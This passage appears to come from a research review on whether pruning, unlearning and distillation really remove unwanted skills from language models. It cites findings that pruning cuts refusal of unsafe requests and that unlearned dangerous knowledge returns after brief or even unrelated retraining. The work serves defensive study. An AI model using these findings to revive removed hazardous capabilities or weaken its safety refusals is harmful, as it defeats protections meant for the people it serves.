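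Guessing can hide a collapse like this. Llama kept 76% of its general knowledge score, but it had started at only 32% on a test where guessing gets 25%. Its final score was therefore about 24%, so it kept none of its advantage over guessing.

Pruning also made the models less safe. They refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Anyone pruning a model to make it safer should therefore include refusals among the skills to keep.

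Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the models on answers from the unpruned versions, with examples of both abilities in the data. The table gives the share of the original score that each model had:

| Model | Function calling: pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens | Arithmetic: pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 88% | 90% | 7% | 38% | 58% |
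| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 54% | 62% | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 93% | 77% | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4% | 97% | 98% | 2% | 21% | 37% |

Training on a million tokens took fewer than 400 steps, so a short training run can be enough for a model that fails nearly every function call to do well. Part of the damage was to the format, since the pruned Llama wrote a readable function call for only 6% of the prompts. Arithmetic returned more slowly, possibly because pruning destroyed more of it. But the training examples resembled the test questions, and there was no control network without these skills, so the results in the table could reflect either recovery or new learning.

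An ability can also fail in parts. Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, tested models that turn spoken-style requests into commands. "Dim the bedroom light to 50" requires an operation (set), a device (the bedroom light), an argument (brightness) and a value (50). They pruned several Qwen models, then fine-tuned them on such commands. At 50% pruning, the average loss of accuracy in models without experts was:

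- 24.2 points for the device and 21.1 for the operation
- 20.7 points for the value and 14.5 for the argument

Performance fell more on the details than on the general intent, though the gap between device and operation is small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operations and arguments come from a short list that repeats across requests, while devices and values depend on each home. A Python model might fail in an equivalent way by writing a program with the right structure but the wrong variable.

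One of the pruned models also refused 80.8% of the requests it should have carried out, compared with 7.7% before pruning. It correctly did nothing on 99.9% of impossible requests, so a test with only impossible requests would have made it look excellent. Tests of unwanted skills have the same weakness, because a model that refuses every chemistry question scores zero on chemistry even if it has kept the skill.

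### Why uneven damage is not selection

Martra, Dhoka et al. and Zhang et al. did not choose which abilities would survive. Arithmetic collapsed both when Martra removed neurons and when Dhoka et al. removed layers, so it may be fragile under most heavy pruning. If someone prunes a model for French and finds that it can no longer do arithmetic, the French examples may have had no influence on that loss. In that case, the same method would fail to remove an unwanted skill that withstands pruning better.

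Evidence that pruning selects for the target skill has to show that changing the target changes which skills are lost. One test is to prune the same model twice to the same size, once for Python and once for French, and measure both skills in both pruned models. If each model keeps its own target skill and loses the other, the attribution scores are selecting for the target. If both models keep French and lose Python, French is more robust to pruning.

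*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a larger grid of this kind, made by pruning the weights for one ability at a time and measuring the effect on all the others. For any two of these sets of weights, the weights in both made up less than 3.3% of the weights in either. Removing one set could still damage another ability, though, and one ability could not be removed from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without wrecking the whole model. A small overlap between two sets of weights is therefore not enough to show that two skills are separate, and it is necessary to remove each set and test both skills.

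### Pruned concepts that come back

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied what happens when training continues after pruning. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to label the names of people, places and organisations. They then zeroed the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. Its F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes of further training on the data raised it to 0.915.

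The concept mostly moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had responded to something similar. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also began responding to "Damascus" and "Maltese". A list of the neurons that hold an unwanted skill can therefore be out of date after brief retraining.

This is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived pruning. The original fine-tuning took only three passes through the data, so two passes might be nearly enough to relearn the task from general language ability. Lo and colleagues don't report a control network trained anew for two passes, which would have settled the question.

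Lo and colleagues did try random pruning on a different small model, DistilGPT2. Surprisingly, removing random neurons lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, while removing the place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The randomly pruned model also recovered more slowly. They take this difference as a sign that quick recovery is specific to pruning a concept. A simpler reading is that, in this model, the neurons they picked mattered less to the task than the average neuron, so there was less to recover.

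### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Research on unlearning has better evidence on whether a lost skill is hidden or gone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that at least 88% of the original accuracy could be recovered after every method it tested, when the knowledge came from the model's original training and the model still worked well on other tasks. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives one reason ordinary tests miss this. Small changes to the weights near the output can ruin accuracy and perplexity while the model's internal features stay intact.

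Newer methods do somewhat better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes one that leaves a model slower to relearn what it forgot than three standard methods do, but the model still falls short of one retrained without the unwanted data.

Training can revive a skill without being about that skill. *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning, includes retraining on texts of varying relevance. Even barely relevant text improved answers about the forgotten subject after all three unlearning methods tested, and the meaningless filler text Lorem Ipsum helped slightly in some cases. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that harmless data can bring back forgotten content, and attributes this to syntax. Recovery training on Python might likewise revive a skill that pruning had disrupted, so tests of unwanted skills should come after recovery training, even if the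 model passed them before it.

The format of the question also matters. Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about certain places, and it refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" They then used a much smaller model to suggest answers and asked Qwen whether each one was right. When the true answer was on the list, Qwen picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. These were easy facts, and over all 159 questions the small model's most common suggestion was right slightly more often than Qwen's pick. Still, the refusals did not mean that Qwen had forgotten the answers.

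The Perl experiments are closer to removing a skill. They used RMU, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on unwanted text, and graded Perl programs by running them. Changing many layers often harmed another programming language, Bash, or produced empty or cut-off answers before the run could stop cleanly. Changing a single layer worked in all five runs, with little measured harm to Python, Bash or general text. But all five models regained at least half of their lost Perl performance after training on just eight examples. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language from scratch, although a model that already knows Python and Bash has a head start.

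Proud and Fram also tried four methods that locate the relevant weights or features and then change only those. None clearly beat untargeted changes or changes made at random places. Like the tie between attribution and random pruning on Python, this result is another reason to include a random control.

### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues asked whether a model that behaves exactly as if it had never learned a skill has lost that skill. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical.

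In up to 500 steps of training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A network trained from scratch to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills. Identical outputs are therefore not evidence that a skill has been removed, and a model's starting weights greatly affect how quickly it learns the skill again.

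This suggests suppressing the skill with ordinary unlearning, then distilling the result into a network with random weights. The new network learns only from the old one's predictions, which no longer show the skill, so most of the hidden knowledge is not transferred. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, and relearning became much slower each time. In some cases it was nearly as slow as in a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

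Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 restarts it from random weights. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the wanted skills. At the strongest setting, the network resisted relearning as well as one fully retrained on filtered data, and used 60–80% of the compute.

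The method worked less well when Lee and colleagues used it to remove dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Google's existing model Gemma-2-2B. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its general knowledge scores fell by 4.9% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

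These results complicate the comparison between pruning and distillation for Python. The pruned Llama models had a head start because they kept trained weights, but those weights may also hold remnants of every other skill. A new network trained only to match a teacher's predictions on Python files has had much less opportunity to learn chemistry, so it could be the better narrow model even if its loss on Python is higher. Giving both models the same relearning test on chemistry would show whether it is.
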